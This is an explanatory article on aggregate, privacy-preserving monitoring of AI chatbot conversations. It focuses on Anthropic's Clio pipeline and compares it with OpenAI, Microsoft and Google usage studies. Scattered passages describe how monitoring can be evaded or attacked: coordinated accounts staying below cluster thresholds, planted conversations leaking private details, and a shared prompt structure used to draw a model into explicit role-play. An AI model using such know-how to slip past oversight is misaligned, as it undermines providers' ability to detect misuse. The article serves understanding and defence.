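# Privacy-Preserving Aggregate Monitoring of Deployed AI Models

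## What is aggregate monitoring of AI conversations?

Aggregate monitoring lets the company behind an AI model learn from its users' conversations without having staff read them. Software reads the conversations and sorts them into groups, and people see only a description of each group and a count of the conversations in it. The best-documented system is Clio, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in December 2024 and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), compares the system to Google Trends, which reports what people search for without identifying who searched.

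Aggregate monitoring uses the provider's logs, which can include every message and reply, the account behind them, the time, the language, and any actions the model took with outside tools. Retention rules limit how long the provider keeps these logs, and some business customers have contracts under which it keeps nothing.

Providers look at these logs partly to catch misuse. In September 2024 Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts broke the company's rules, although no single conversation did. Providers also want to know how the model itself behaves. They test models before release, but a test only covers problems that somebody thought of. So when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer, in October 2024, it ran Clio on a large sample of sessions in which Claude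 did so, to look for harms its testers had missed. Clio can also answer a fixed question about the model's conduct, which Anthropic calls a facet, for every conversation in a sample. One example in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) is whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point.

### Three ways of looking

The obvious method is for a person to read the conversations, and companies still do a lot of this. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Both companies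 do this to improve answers rather than to monitor use, but the user's exposure is the same, because a stranger sees everything they typed except what was removed beforehand.

A classifier is a program that scores each conversation on its own for a particular problem, such as sexual content or fraud. A reviewer may open a conversation only if its score is high enough. This exposes far fewer people, though some of them are flagged by mistake. In the technical paper on Clio, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) report that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with their résumés, possibly because résumés contain so much personal information. Such an error can expose that information to a reviewer for no good reason. A classifier also finds only what it was designed to find, and because it scores conversations one at a time, it would have missed the spam network.

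Aggregate monitoring shows an analyst a list of groups of similar conversations, called "clusters" in Clio. Each cluster has a title, a short description and a size. Anthropic gives the example title "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails". The analyst learns that a number of people are doing this, but not who they are or what they wrote. Grouping conversations this way leaves out rare events. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is no use for spotting a single case of extreme misuse, which a classifier might catch.

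In practice, companies combine the methods. When a cluster looks suspicious to Anthropic's safety staff, a few authorized people read conversations from the accounts in it.

Tamkin and colleagues name four obstacles to reading a large sample of conversations. First, users tell these systems private things. An automated check of 5,000 Claude conversations found that about 10% contained details that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization. Second, reviewing is repetitive and the material can be distressing. Third, there are far too many messages to review, with millions sent each day. Fourth, competitors can learn from usage data who a company's customers are.

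Software deals well with two of these. It does not get distressed, and a Clio run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, by the paper's estimate. It does not address commercial secrecy, which is a reason not to publish findings however the company obtained them. It only partly addresses sensitivity, because it still has to write its descriptions from private text, and some of that text may appear in them.

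### Ten users

Statistical agencies have faced this question for decades whenever they publish a census or survey, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them. An invented table is enough to introduce it. Suppose a company removes the names of ten people who asked its chatbot for help with debt, then publishes the following about them.

| Row | Age | Town | Job | Cause of the debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
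| 1 | 20–29 | Eastham | Nurse | Credit cards |
| 2 | 20–29 | Eastham | Nurse | Unpaid rent |
| 3 | 20–29 | Eastham | Nurse | Failed business |
| 4 | 30–39 | Eastham | Teacher | Gambling |
| 5 | 30–39 | Eastham | Teacher | Gambling |
| 6 | 30–39 | Eastham | Teacher | Gambling |
| 7 | 40–49 | Millbrook | Driver | Medical bills |
| 8 | 40–49 | Millbrook | Driver | Credit cards |
| 9 | 40–49 | Millbrook | Driver | Divorce |
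| 10 | 40–49 | Eastham | Nurse | Unpaid tax |

Age, town and job are quasi-identifiers, which are details that don't identify anyone on their own but can single someone out when combined. Four of the ten people are in their forties, seven live in Eastham and four are nurses, but only the person in row 10 fits all three descriptions.

Suppose that Maria, a 44-year-old nurse in Eastham, once told a neighbor that she had asked the chatbot about her debts. The neighbor finds row 10 and learns that Maria owes tax. Linking a record to a particular person is called re-identification, or identity disclosure among statisticians. The guide *Measuring Risk* notes that an intruder who makes the link also learns everything else in the record.

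The neighbor can be sure only because he knows Maria is in the table. Otherwise row 10 could be any Eastham nurse in her forties, and there may be thirty of them. sdcTools' *Microdata*, a chapter of a handbook for European statistical agencies, likewise says that being unique in the published sample matters most when the intruder knows the person took part.

Tom is a 35-year-old teacher in Eastham, and a colleague knows that he used the chatbot for the same purpose. She cannot tell which of rows 4, 5 and 6 is his, but all three list gambling, so she learns something private about him without finding his record. This is called attribute disclosure. A minimum group size of three, which withholds any group of fewer than three people, would not have prevented it, because the group contains three teachers.

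Totals can reveal information about a single contributor even without individual rows. Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2004), in *Database Security and Confidentiality*, imagine a table of corporate research spending by county and product. Several firms might contribute to the figure for business-planning software in King County, Washington, but most of the money would be Microsoft's, so the total would give Microsoft's rivals a good idea of its strategy.

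Suppose the company now deletes the last column, and the school's website shows that Eastham has exactly three teachers in their thirties. All three must then be in the table, so anyone who checks knows that Tom asked a chatbot about debt, though nobody can tell which row is his. Learning that someone is in the data at all is called membership disclosure. It does harm whenever the data cover only people with something to hide or fear. LMU Open Science Center's *Privacy Concepts* gives the example of a study of undocumented immigrants. An attacker does not always need to see the rows. OpenDP's *Membership*, a tutorial from a privacy software project, demonstrates an attack that uses only the answers to queries about a dataset.

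Not every unwelcome inference is a disclosure. If a national survey found that most teachers in debt had gambled, people might suspect Tom, but they would suspect him just as much if he had never used the chatbot. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of European data protection authorities, makes a similar distinction. It counts an inference against a dataset's anonymity only if the inference depends on that dataset and could not have come from general knowledge or facts about the population at large. Anthropic likewise sees no privacy harm in learning that some Claude users are job hunting, since that is true of millions of people and identifies none of them.

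Conversations are harder to protect than the table, which has three quasi-identifiers that anyone can list. A conversation has no fixed columns, so a sick dog, a street name or a manager's odd habit might serve as a quasi-identifier, and the more details a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. A release can also harm more than one person. Anthropic counts it as a failure if a release reveals something sensitive about the members of one recognizable local congregation, or about a company's unannounced products.

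### Risk against usefulness

Disclosure control means the methods that agencies use to publish data without exposing the people in it. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, these methods mostly restrict or modify what the agency releases. The law requires European statistical offices to use them.

All of them remove information. Deleting the age and job columns above makes Maria one of seven people in Eastham, with five different causes of debt among them, but a researcher can no longer find out whether nurses and teachers get into debt for different reasons. The guide *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* observes that releasing nothing carries no risk but is no use to anyone.

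Duncan and colleagues put numbers on both sides. They define usefulness, $U$, as one divided by the mean squared error of the researcher's estimate, and risk, $R$, as one divided by the mean squared error of a snooper's guess about one person. Suppose an agency holds $n$ incomes with variance $\sigma^2$ and adds random noise with variance $\lambda^2\sigma^2$ to each before publishing. For a researcher who wants the average income, and a snooper who has already found the right record and reads off the published figure, this gives

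$$U = \frac{n}{(1+\lambda^2)\,\sigma^2}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\lambda^2\sigma^2}.$$

For 10,000 incomes with a standard deviation of 20,000 euros and $\lambda = 1$, the noise raises the typical error in the researcher's average from 200 euros to about 283, and the typical error in the snooper's estimate of one person's income from zero to 20,000. Because the sample size appears in $U$ but not in $R$, an average over enough people stays accurate despite noise that makes the individual figures nearly worthless. This is the main reason to think that useful statistics and privacy can coexist.

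The effect of the noise depends on the question. A researcher who uses the noisy incomes to predict another variable that the agency did not alter will find a slope that is too small by a factor of $1+\lambda^2$. If $\lambda = 1$, the slope will be half its true size, and more data will not correct it. The paper calls a plot of $R$ against $U$ for each amount of noise an R-U confidentiality map. An agency can use the map to compare methods and choose a point.

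Nobody has such a formula for prose. Clio protects privacy mainly by keeping descriptions vague and requiring a minimum number of users per cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say its output is too rich for formal guarantees to apply easily, so they estimate the risk by testing for leaks. They also accept that the protections may hide some important clusters, including discussions of certain public figures and organizations. The acceptable level of risk depends on the topic. Anthropic is much less worried about an attacker who narrows a swimming cluster to twenty real people than about one who does the same with a cluster on ending a relationship.

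### Who receives the output

The right point on that scale depends on who will see the result. Under the EDPB guidelines, the same information can be anonymous in one organization's hands and personal data in another's. Statistical agencies handle this by offering several kinds of access at once. sdcTools describes public files, more detailed research files available under a license or access agreement, and supervised laboratories where approved researchers work on more identifiable records and staff check their results. The output of aggregate monitoring also has three audiences: the provider's safety team, outside researchers and the public.

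Anthropic turns off much of Clio's privacy protection when its safety team uses the tool. Safety runs drop the minimum group size and skip the final check for private details, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts, which they need to do to ban anyone. Restricted access protects users instead. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that only a small number of authorized staff can see these results. A cluster description adds little risk when its readers are already allowed to open the conversations. The main risk is that one of them abuses the access or that the company widens it. Claims about how well Clio protects privacy generally concern the research version and do not apply to safety runs.

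Outside researchers got their first access in 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams at Stanford, at Oxford and at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote its own questions and received cluster descriptions and counts from about 250,000 conversations, but never the conversations themselves. Anthropic staff read every cluster first and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them, depending on the study. These recipients are a modest risk, since Anthropic chose them and they signed agreements. However, the EDPB warns against relying too heavily on such agreements, because a contract can support technical protection but does not have the force of a legal ban. A badly worded question can also put conversations in the wrong category, and Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch when no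 one can read the originals. The teams could first try their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and check the answers against the text. But WildChat leans toward casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

Anthropic then published the same data the three teams had received, so it had to be safe for anyone to hold. For a public release, Anthropic borrows a standard from the UK's data protection regulator, the "motivated intruder", a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public source to do it. Anthropic assumes that this person also has the best AI models available and knows how Clio works. Similarly, when the EU's top court considered whether a press release contained personal data, it had to take account of what investigative journalists could work out,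 because journalists were among the intended readers. Re-identification tends to get easier as techniques improve and more data becomes available. The EDPB therefore advises anyone who holds anonymized data to retest it periodically, but retesting does little about copies that other people have already downloaded.

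## How are conversations turned into group summaries?

In Clio, a small model writes a sentence or two about each conversation, a program groups similar sentences, and a larger model writes a title and short description for each group. When OpenAI studied ChatGPT, its researchers instead drew up lists of labels in advance, had a model label each message, and counted the results. Microsoft and Google combine the two approaches.

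Clio is the easiest system to follow in detail because Tamkin and colleagues published the main prompts Anthropic gives its models. Anthropic says the prompts it used in 2026 were substantially the same.

### From a conversation to a sentence

Suppose Maria, the nurse from the invented table, tells Claude that she works at St Brigid's hospital in Eastham, that she never declared her pay from two years of extra night shifts, and that the tax office wants 6,400 euros by March 3. She asks for a letter asking to pay in installments. Claude drafts one, then shortens it at her request. Finally, she asks how to tell her husband, Paul, who doesn't know about the debt.

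Whether Clio receives the whole conversation depends on how the analyst draws the sample. One method picks conversations at random, so each has the same chance of being included. The other picks Claude's replies at random, keeps the latest one picked from each conversation, and passes on the transcript up to that point. Longer conversations are therefore more likely to be included. Maria's has three replies, so it is about three times as likely to be included as a conversation with one, but if only her second reply from Claude is picked, the transcript ends before the question about Paul.

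An analyst can also narrow the sample with a yes-or-no question. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic had a model check whether each conversation related to American politics or voting, "even if only loosely", and analyzed only those that did.

The next step is facet extraction, in which Clio answers the analyst's questions about each conversation. A program can compute some facets, such as the number of messages, without a model. For the others, Anthropic gives the whole conversation to a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 paper), along with a question such as what task the user wants done. Anthropic instructs the model to answer in English, in at most two sentences, and to leave out names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses and all proper nouns. The software also supplies the opening words of the answer, such as "The task is to", so that the answers share a form.

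Maria's conversation might be summarized as: "The task is to write a letter asking a tax office to let a nurse pay the tax on undeclared night shifts in installments." This leaves out the hospital, the town, the sum and the deadline. It also leaves out Paul, because the model has only two sentences to summarize the whole conversation, and the letter took up most of it. When Anthropic staff compared summaries with the original conversations, the most common fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the topics.

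The summary still includes her job and the undeclared shifts, because "nurse" is not a proper noun and the prompt's examples of what to leave out don't include jobs or ages. The prompt also tells the model not to hesitate over harmful or sensitive topics, since vague summaries would be useless for catching misuse. A model that follows both instructions will remove the name of a person who did something wrong but describe clearly what they did.

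Small errors can enter here too. In one WildChat conversation, a user wanted a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing, but "video marketing" became "digital marketing" in the summary. Every later step works from the summary, so none could correct the error.

### From sentences to groups

A program cannot easily detect from the words alone that "asking a tax office for installments" and "requesting a payment plan for overdue property tax" are close in meaning. Clio therefore uses a model to convert each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The model, all-mpnet-base-v2, is public and was trained on more than a billion pairs of texts. Each embedding has 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map, so a program can measure the distance between two summaries. Maria's sentence ends up near other requests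 about tax debts and far from requests to repair a website.

The software embeds the summary, not the conversation, so the analyst's question determines which users it treats as similar. If the analyst had asked about prompting style, the software might have grouped Maria with people who ask for shorter drafts, whatever their subject.

To form groups, Clio uses k-means, a standard method in which $k$ is the number of groups and someone has to choose it beforehand. The program places $k$ centers among the points and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average position of the points assigned to it, which may leave some points closer to a different center, so it assigns them all again. It repeats this until the groups settle. Each round reduces, or at least does not increase, the total squared distance between the points and their centers,

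$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of summary $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the center of its group.

K-means assigns every conversation to a group, however poorly it fits, so a truly odd request usually joins the nearest large group and goes unnoticed there. The borders between groups are also partly arbitrary. Tamkin and colleagues say that conversations form a continuous spread rather than separate clumps, but that k-means still works surprisingly well for identifying neighborhoods within it.

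Clio's developers adjust the number of groups, $k$, to the size of the sample. They may use many thousands of groups, but they keep the exact values secret because anyone who knew them could estimate how many coordinated conversations a spam operation could hold before Clio showed it as a separate group.

### The minimum group size

Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It needs both limits because one person who asked for 200 versions of the same letter could fill a cluster large enough to pass the conversation limit. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of how to attack systems like Clio, uses 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. Anthropic has not published its own numbers. Anthropic also applies the account minimum to overlaps between clusters, so a large group does not automatically reveal a tiny subgroup.

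Suppose Maria's cluster has 140 conversations from 120 accounts and survives. If only five other people had written about tax debts, the six people's conversations might have formed their own cluster with a large $k$, and Clio would have deleted it. With a smaller $k$, they would have joined a broader cluster about debt letters, and the word "tax" might not have appeared anywhere.

The minimum therefore limits how specific the results can be. A sample of 100,000 conversations split into 1,000 clusters averages 100 per cluster. A minimum of 50 would remove the smaller clusters, while a minimum of 200 would remove most of them unless the analyst used fewer, broader ones. A larger sample can keep specific topics above the minimum. A topic that comes up once in 10,000 conversations yields ten cases in a sample of 100,000 but a hundred in a sample of a million. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums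 substantially in future studies, after outside testers recognized a popular open-source tool from a cluster's description. It will need to process more conversations to keep the same level of detail.

### Titles, descriptions and the privacy grade

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 paper, names each surviving cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries from other clusters that are closest to the cluster's center. Without the outside summaries for contrast, the model might call Maria's cluster "Help with official letters", which would fit several neighboring clusters equally well. Anthropic asks the model for a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, and again tells it to leave out private information.

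The model might name the group "Draft letters requesting payment plans for overdue taxes" and describe its users as wanting help writing to tax authorities, often after an unexpected bill. Maria's summary had a 36% chance of being among the 50 that the model saw. Even if it was, the model should leave out her job and the night shifts, because Anthropic wants names that reflect most of the group. Focusing on the majority also hides minorities an analyst might care about. If four of the 140 users wanted to hide income from the tax office, the model had a one-in-six chance of seeing none of their summaries, and a good chance of ignoring any it did see.

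A separate prompt then grades each name and description for privacy.

| Grade | What the text could reveal |
|---|---|
| 1 | An individual or a very small group |
| 2 | A specific company, school, community or similar group |
| 3 | A set of a few thousand people |
| 4 | Someone's identity, but only with a lot of extra context |
| 5 | Nothing that identifies anyone |

Tamkin and colleagues treat grades of 3 and above as acceptable, and Clio removes clusters with lower grades. The grade measures whether a text identifies someone, not how sensitive it is. In the examples Anthropic gives the model, advice on a marketing website for a named bubble-tea shop gets a 2, while a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5.

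Maria's cluster would also get a 5, but the grader receives only the cluster's name and description, not the conversations. If the description had mentioned "nurses with undeclared income from night shifts", the grader could not have determined whether that applied to forty people or only Maria.

### What the analyst sees

A run can produce thousands of clusters, too many to read as a list, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the names and descriptions of the clusters and uses k-means to divide them into neighborhoods of about 40, which is few enough for Claude to consider together. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood and merges duplicates across neighborhoods. It then assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category to suit what has ended up in it. The whole procedure repeats until only a few categories remain at the top. The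 target number of categories shrinks by the same factor at each level,

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}}=\left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)},$$

where $n_l$ is the number at level $l$ and $L$ is the number of levels. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is one tenth, so the middle level has about 100.

Maria's cluster might sit under "Help with tax filing and disputes", which might sit under a broader category, "Assist with personal finances and official paperwork". That broader category gives only the general subject. Real top-level categories can be even vaguer. For example, "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" included a conversation in which a WildChat user asked which everyday concepts are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", and one in which another user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics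 processor while training a language model.

Anthropic also tells the model that clusters clearly describing harmful behavior are "slightly preferred" when it names the broader categories. This is useful for a safety team looking for such behavior, but a drawback for anyone measuring how common it is. Anthropic warns researchers that the descriptions sometimes reflect a worst-case interpretation.

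Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a tree or as a map. A program called UMAP draws the map by reducing the 768 numbers to two while keeping neighbors as close together as possible. Analysts can color the map by another facet, such as language or how often Claude refused, and can see whether a cluster is growing. On this screen, Maria's conversation adds one to a count of 140. The map does not affect the counts.

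### What a run costs

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Reading the conversations accounts for $45.00. The small model processes 130 million tokens (words or pieces of words), assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation plus 300 tokens of instructions. Naming the clusters costs $3.75, and building the hierarchy costs six cents.

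The two smaller figures in the cost estimate look too low. The paper assumes 1,000 clusters and 100 tokens per summary, so showing the model 100 summaries for each cluster would take 10 million tokens, not the 1 million in the estimate. The hierarchy figure allows only 600 tokens of output, although Claude is supposed to reason about where each of the 1,000 clusters belongs. The estimate also omits the privacy grade. Filling these gaps would bring the cost of a run to perhaps $80 or $90 at 2024 prices, still less than a tenth of a cent per conversation. A person who spent one minute on each conversation would need nearly 1,700 hours.

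The estimate also covers only one question. Each further question that a model has to answer costs about another $45, because the model has to read all the conversations again.

### Labels from a fixed list

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examines how consumer use changed after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The team, which included OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, used fixed categories instead of clusters. Software first removed personal details from the messages. A model then classified each message by whether it was for work, its topic, what the user wanted from the exchange, how satisfied the user seemed, and which work activity it matched.

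For the first question, the model judges whether the last message seems likely to be part of someone's job, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The prompt, a copy of which is on Ecosyste.ms, gives "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. The researchers chose to label messages because some people cover many subjects in one long conversation, which makes a single label for it meaningless. The longest list of labels is for work activities. It has 333 categories based on a US government database of what people do in their jobs, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*.

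Under this system, Maria's request for a letter would probably be labelled as non-work, as writing, and as "doing", OpenAI's term for asking the model to produce something. If the sample also included her message about Paul, that message would get its own labels, probably relationships and "asking". The fixed labels can therefore capture the second topic, which the Clio summary dropped, but they don't record the tax debt, so nobody could learn from the totals that people use ChatGPT to negotiate with tax offices. OpenAI publishes the results as percentages. *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were "expressing", which covers personal reflection and play.

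OpenAI also wanted to compare occupations, so it had to link messages to data about users' jobs. It did this in a data clean room, where researchers can run calculations on linked records without direct access to them. In their summary of this method, the researchers write that "none of our analyses report aggregates for groups with less than 100 users". United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* lists this minimum as a clean-room threshold, while Annamalai and colleagues take it to cover everything the study published. The wording allows either reading. Which reading is correct makes little difference to the headline percentages, which describe far more than 100 people, but it would matter for a rare label.

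### Mixed designs

Microsoft starts with fixed labels, then looks for clusters within them. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. Software deleted personal information such as names, addresses, identity numbers and bank details, and a model then wrote a short English summary that was meant to avoid the user's own words. All later analysis used only the summaries. Microsoft's earlier report on 37.5 million conversations, *It's About Time* (2025), also used summaries.

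Clinicians at the company had written a list of 12 intents, such as "Symptom Questions & Health Concerns" and "Coverage & Benefits". A model assigned one to each conversation and recorded whom the question was about and which symptoms or conditions the user mentioned. Another model then sorted batches of summaries with the same intent into named groups. Unlike Clio, this method has no separate k-means step.

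The paper mentions no minimum group size and no final check on the names of the groups. It states that no researcher ever saw raw conversations. But clinical scientists labeled a sample of conversations "available for human review" to test the labels, and the paper does not explain what that sample contained.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues concluded that the share of personal health questions was probably higher than their fixed intent labels indicated. The largest intent, general health information, took 40.7% of conversations, but the model chose that label whenever it could not tell whether a question was personal. Someone who asked about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, could therefore be counted as seeking general information even if they were taking it. The main evidence for the undercount came from the clusters inside that label, which showed that many of the questions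 were about particular treatments and diseases.

ATLAS, Google's study of AI in the economy, covers about 15 million interactions with the Gemini app, Google's AI search mode and its service for developers. PPC Land dates the sample to two weeks in April 2026. Google reports that ATLAS clusters the interactions and maps them to standard lists of occupations and work tasks. It clusters them with an internal tool called OCTO, which Google's *Understanding the AI economy* describes as a way to organize huge amounts of text. Google also removes personal details. Annamalai and colleagues found it unclear whether the intermediate step produces free-form summaries, as in Clio, or only labels. PPC Land reports that 143 languages cleared the study's privacy thresholds, so Google does apply some minimum.

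*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes another study, in which Google used Urania to cluster requests to make and edit images. Urania builds a mathematical privacy guarantee into the clustering.

Anthropic mixes the designs too. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to match more than four million conversations to the US government's list of work tasks. In Clio's 2026 version, researchers can also write multiple-choice questions, and Clio counts the answers without clustering them.

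### Free descriptions or fixed labels?

Free descriptions are better for finding things that nobody thought to ask about. Clio found clusters on interpreting dreams and altered states of consciousness, and on modeling city traffic, though nobody had listed those subjects in advance. This is the main advantage for safety work, because people who misuse a model have good reason to do something the company has not anticipated. Free descriptions also show detail that a broad label hides. For example, an analyst looking at the "writing" category might find a large cluster of formulaic text for search engines.

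Fixed labels are better for counting. OpenAI could report that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% because its model applied the same labels to every message, old or new. Clio can show growth within a single run, but two runs are hard to compare because k-means computes new cluster boundaries for each sample, and the result depends partly on where the centers start. If Maria's cluster had 140 conversations in spring and 90 in fall, fewer people may have needed payment plans, or some conversations may have been assigned to a neighboring cluster.

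Standard lists also let researchers link their results to outside statistics. According to Axios' *Google* (2026), ATLAS found Gemini in use in 70% of jobs, which together account for 90% of US employment. Researchers could not calculate these shares from cluster titles that a model wrote for a single analysis.

A steady count can still be wrong, because a model that misreads a certain kind of message will probably do so every month, making the trend look reliable. Free answers can also mislead. Anthropic warns that if a question asks for a judgment on every conversation, Claude will give one even when there is nothing to go on, and it advises researchers to offer a "nothing notable" option. The same remedy applies to fixed lists of answers, where it is easier to see that the option is missing.

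Fixed labels have a clear privacy advantage over Clio's descriptions. Private details can slip into the descriptions, and someone might plant conversations to make that happen. A label cannot contain anything Maria wrote, because the researchers chose its wording without seeing her message. Annamalai and colleagues agree that predefined labels give an attacker less to exploit than open-ended descriptions. They also point out that with five sets of labels, one of which contains 333, an unusual conversation may have a unique combination.

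## What misuse does it reveal, and what does it miss?

Aggregate monitoring works best on misuse that many accounts repeat, especially when each conversation looks innocent. It is poor at finding rare misuse, however serious. Anthropic has published several cases in which it found abuse through Clio, and all of them involve either heavy traffic or a subject that staff had already decided to watch.

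### Abuse that only shows in bulk

In the spam network of September 2024, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Marketers make such requests every day, so a reviewer who opened one of these conversations would have had no reason to act. Clio grouped the conversations into one large cluster. Staff then investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them.

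Tamkin and colleagues describe two other networks. In one, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Each of these conversations did break the rules. Anthropic doesn't usually ban an account for a single violation of this kind, but it banned these because they were acting together. The other network consisted of several accounts with heavy traffic whose owners were reselling access to Claude, though a question sent through a reseller can look like any other.

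Because Clio compares meanings, it grouped several of these operations even though their formats would have evaded a much simpler program that catches accounts sending identical text. The paper does not give the sizes of the three networks, so an outsider cannot tell how big an operation has to be before Clio finds it. Anthropic also does not report how many similar networks it found by other means, or found late.

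### Elections and product launches

Before the 2024 US election, Trust and Safety staff read clusters drawn only from conversations about politics. Many were harmless, such as explanations of the American political system. Others looked suspicious enough for staff to run Clio again, read a limited number of conversations and remove some accounts. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid even when the material is accurate. Staff could have recognized that kind of violation from a single conversation, but they first had to know which conversations to open, which they learned from the clusters.

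Anthropic reports no large disinformation campaign from this exercise. That is weak evidence that none took place, because Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge.

Clio's contribution to the October 2024 launch of computer use is harder to judge. Staff used its clusters to refine safety measures and act against some accounts, but Anthropic doesn't describe any particular harm that its testers had missed and Clio found.

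### Finding the classifiers' mistakes

Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. It took 500,000 conversations from two weeks in the fall of 2024 and had Claude rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. For every cluster, it compared the average rating with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but they disagreed on some clusters.

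Some clusters had many flags but low ratings. Besides the résumés mentioned earlier, these included programming questions about network security, requests for help choosing a profile picture, and the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. A whole cluster of such flags points to a fault that engineers can fix, while a single one would look like a stray error.

Other clusters had high ratings but few flags. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked Claude to translate it. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an extremely violent and sexual novel, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been harmless, and Claude may have refused the requests in others.

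The comparison treats Claude's ratings as the truth. Anthropic staff had checked these ratings on 200 conversations and found that Claude ranked them much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But the safety tools had already flagged half of those conversations, so the check included few examples of harm that the tools miss. If Claude and the classifiers both overlook a kind of harm, its cluster gets a low rating and few flags, so nothing draws attention to it. Tamkin and colleagues say the results help Anthropic improve its classifiers, but they don't report error rates from before and after the improvements.

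### From a cluster to an account

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, a member of the Trust and Safety team starts with the cluster titles, some of which describe behavior the company prohibits, such as "incite hateful behavior". The interface's "traces" feature opens representative conversations from a cluster for staff with permission to see them. A small group of designated reviewers can then read conversations in a secure environment, examine the accounts behind them and decide whether to ban anyone.

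Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on cluster membership, which is weak evidence about any one person because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, even if it fits poorly. A historian asking about wartime propaganda could be grouped with people who are writing it.

Safety runs keep a link from each cluster to the accounts in it. It is less clear whether research runs delete that link. According to the paper's appendices, Clio processes raw conversations inside a restricted environment, and only the clusters leave it. Only the few staff allowed into that environment can open individual records in a cluster. The paper does not mention deleting the link after a research run, and the software needs account identifiers at least long enough to count the accounts in each cluster. Access rules therefore keep researchers from tracing results back to a user, but anyone who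 could enter the restricted environment might still be able to do so while the underlying records exist.

Anthropic's stated practice is stricter than the design requires. Anthropic (2026) says that nobody, including its own employees, sees the underlying conversations when using the tool for research. If a research run turns up prohibited activity, the company says it passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. The team then has a description and a count, but would presumably have to run its own search to find the accounts.

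### What the threat reports credit

The most detailed recent list of serious misuse is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda and weapons design. The report does not credit Clio in any of these cases. It uses "cluster" to mean a set of related accounts or activities, not a group of similar conversations.

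| Operation | Use of Claude | How Anthropic says it found it |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Scripts, staff contracts and forged government documents | Tip from the investigators All Eyes on Wagner |
| Political campaign in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts written to sound like ordinary citizens | Tip from OpenAI |
| Platform serving virus researchers | Grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily | A biology classifier blocked a request |
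| Research linked to adversarial states | About 35 projects, most of them ordinary civilian science | A sweep of 30 days of activity |
| Covert copying of Claude by rival AI labs | Over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone | Account metadata and classifiers |
| Fake news aimed at rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 invented headlines | "Internal investigations" |
| Guided rockets in Yemen | Guidance and control software | "Internal investigations" |
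| Dating apps with hidden AI personas | About 2.4 million messages in two weeks | Not stated |

"Internal investigations" could include a Clio run, so the missing credit does not prove that Clio played no part. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable or new, so a routine spam network would not have qualified. Its 2025 reports leave similar doubt. In August, Anthropic (2025) covered frauds such as a romance-scam bot and a store for stolen payment cards. In November, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored operation that the company had detected in mid-September. Anthropic credits its Threat Intelligence team in both reports but does not explain what first alerted the team.

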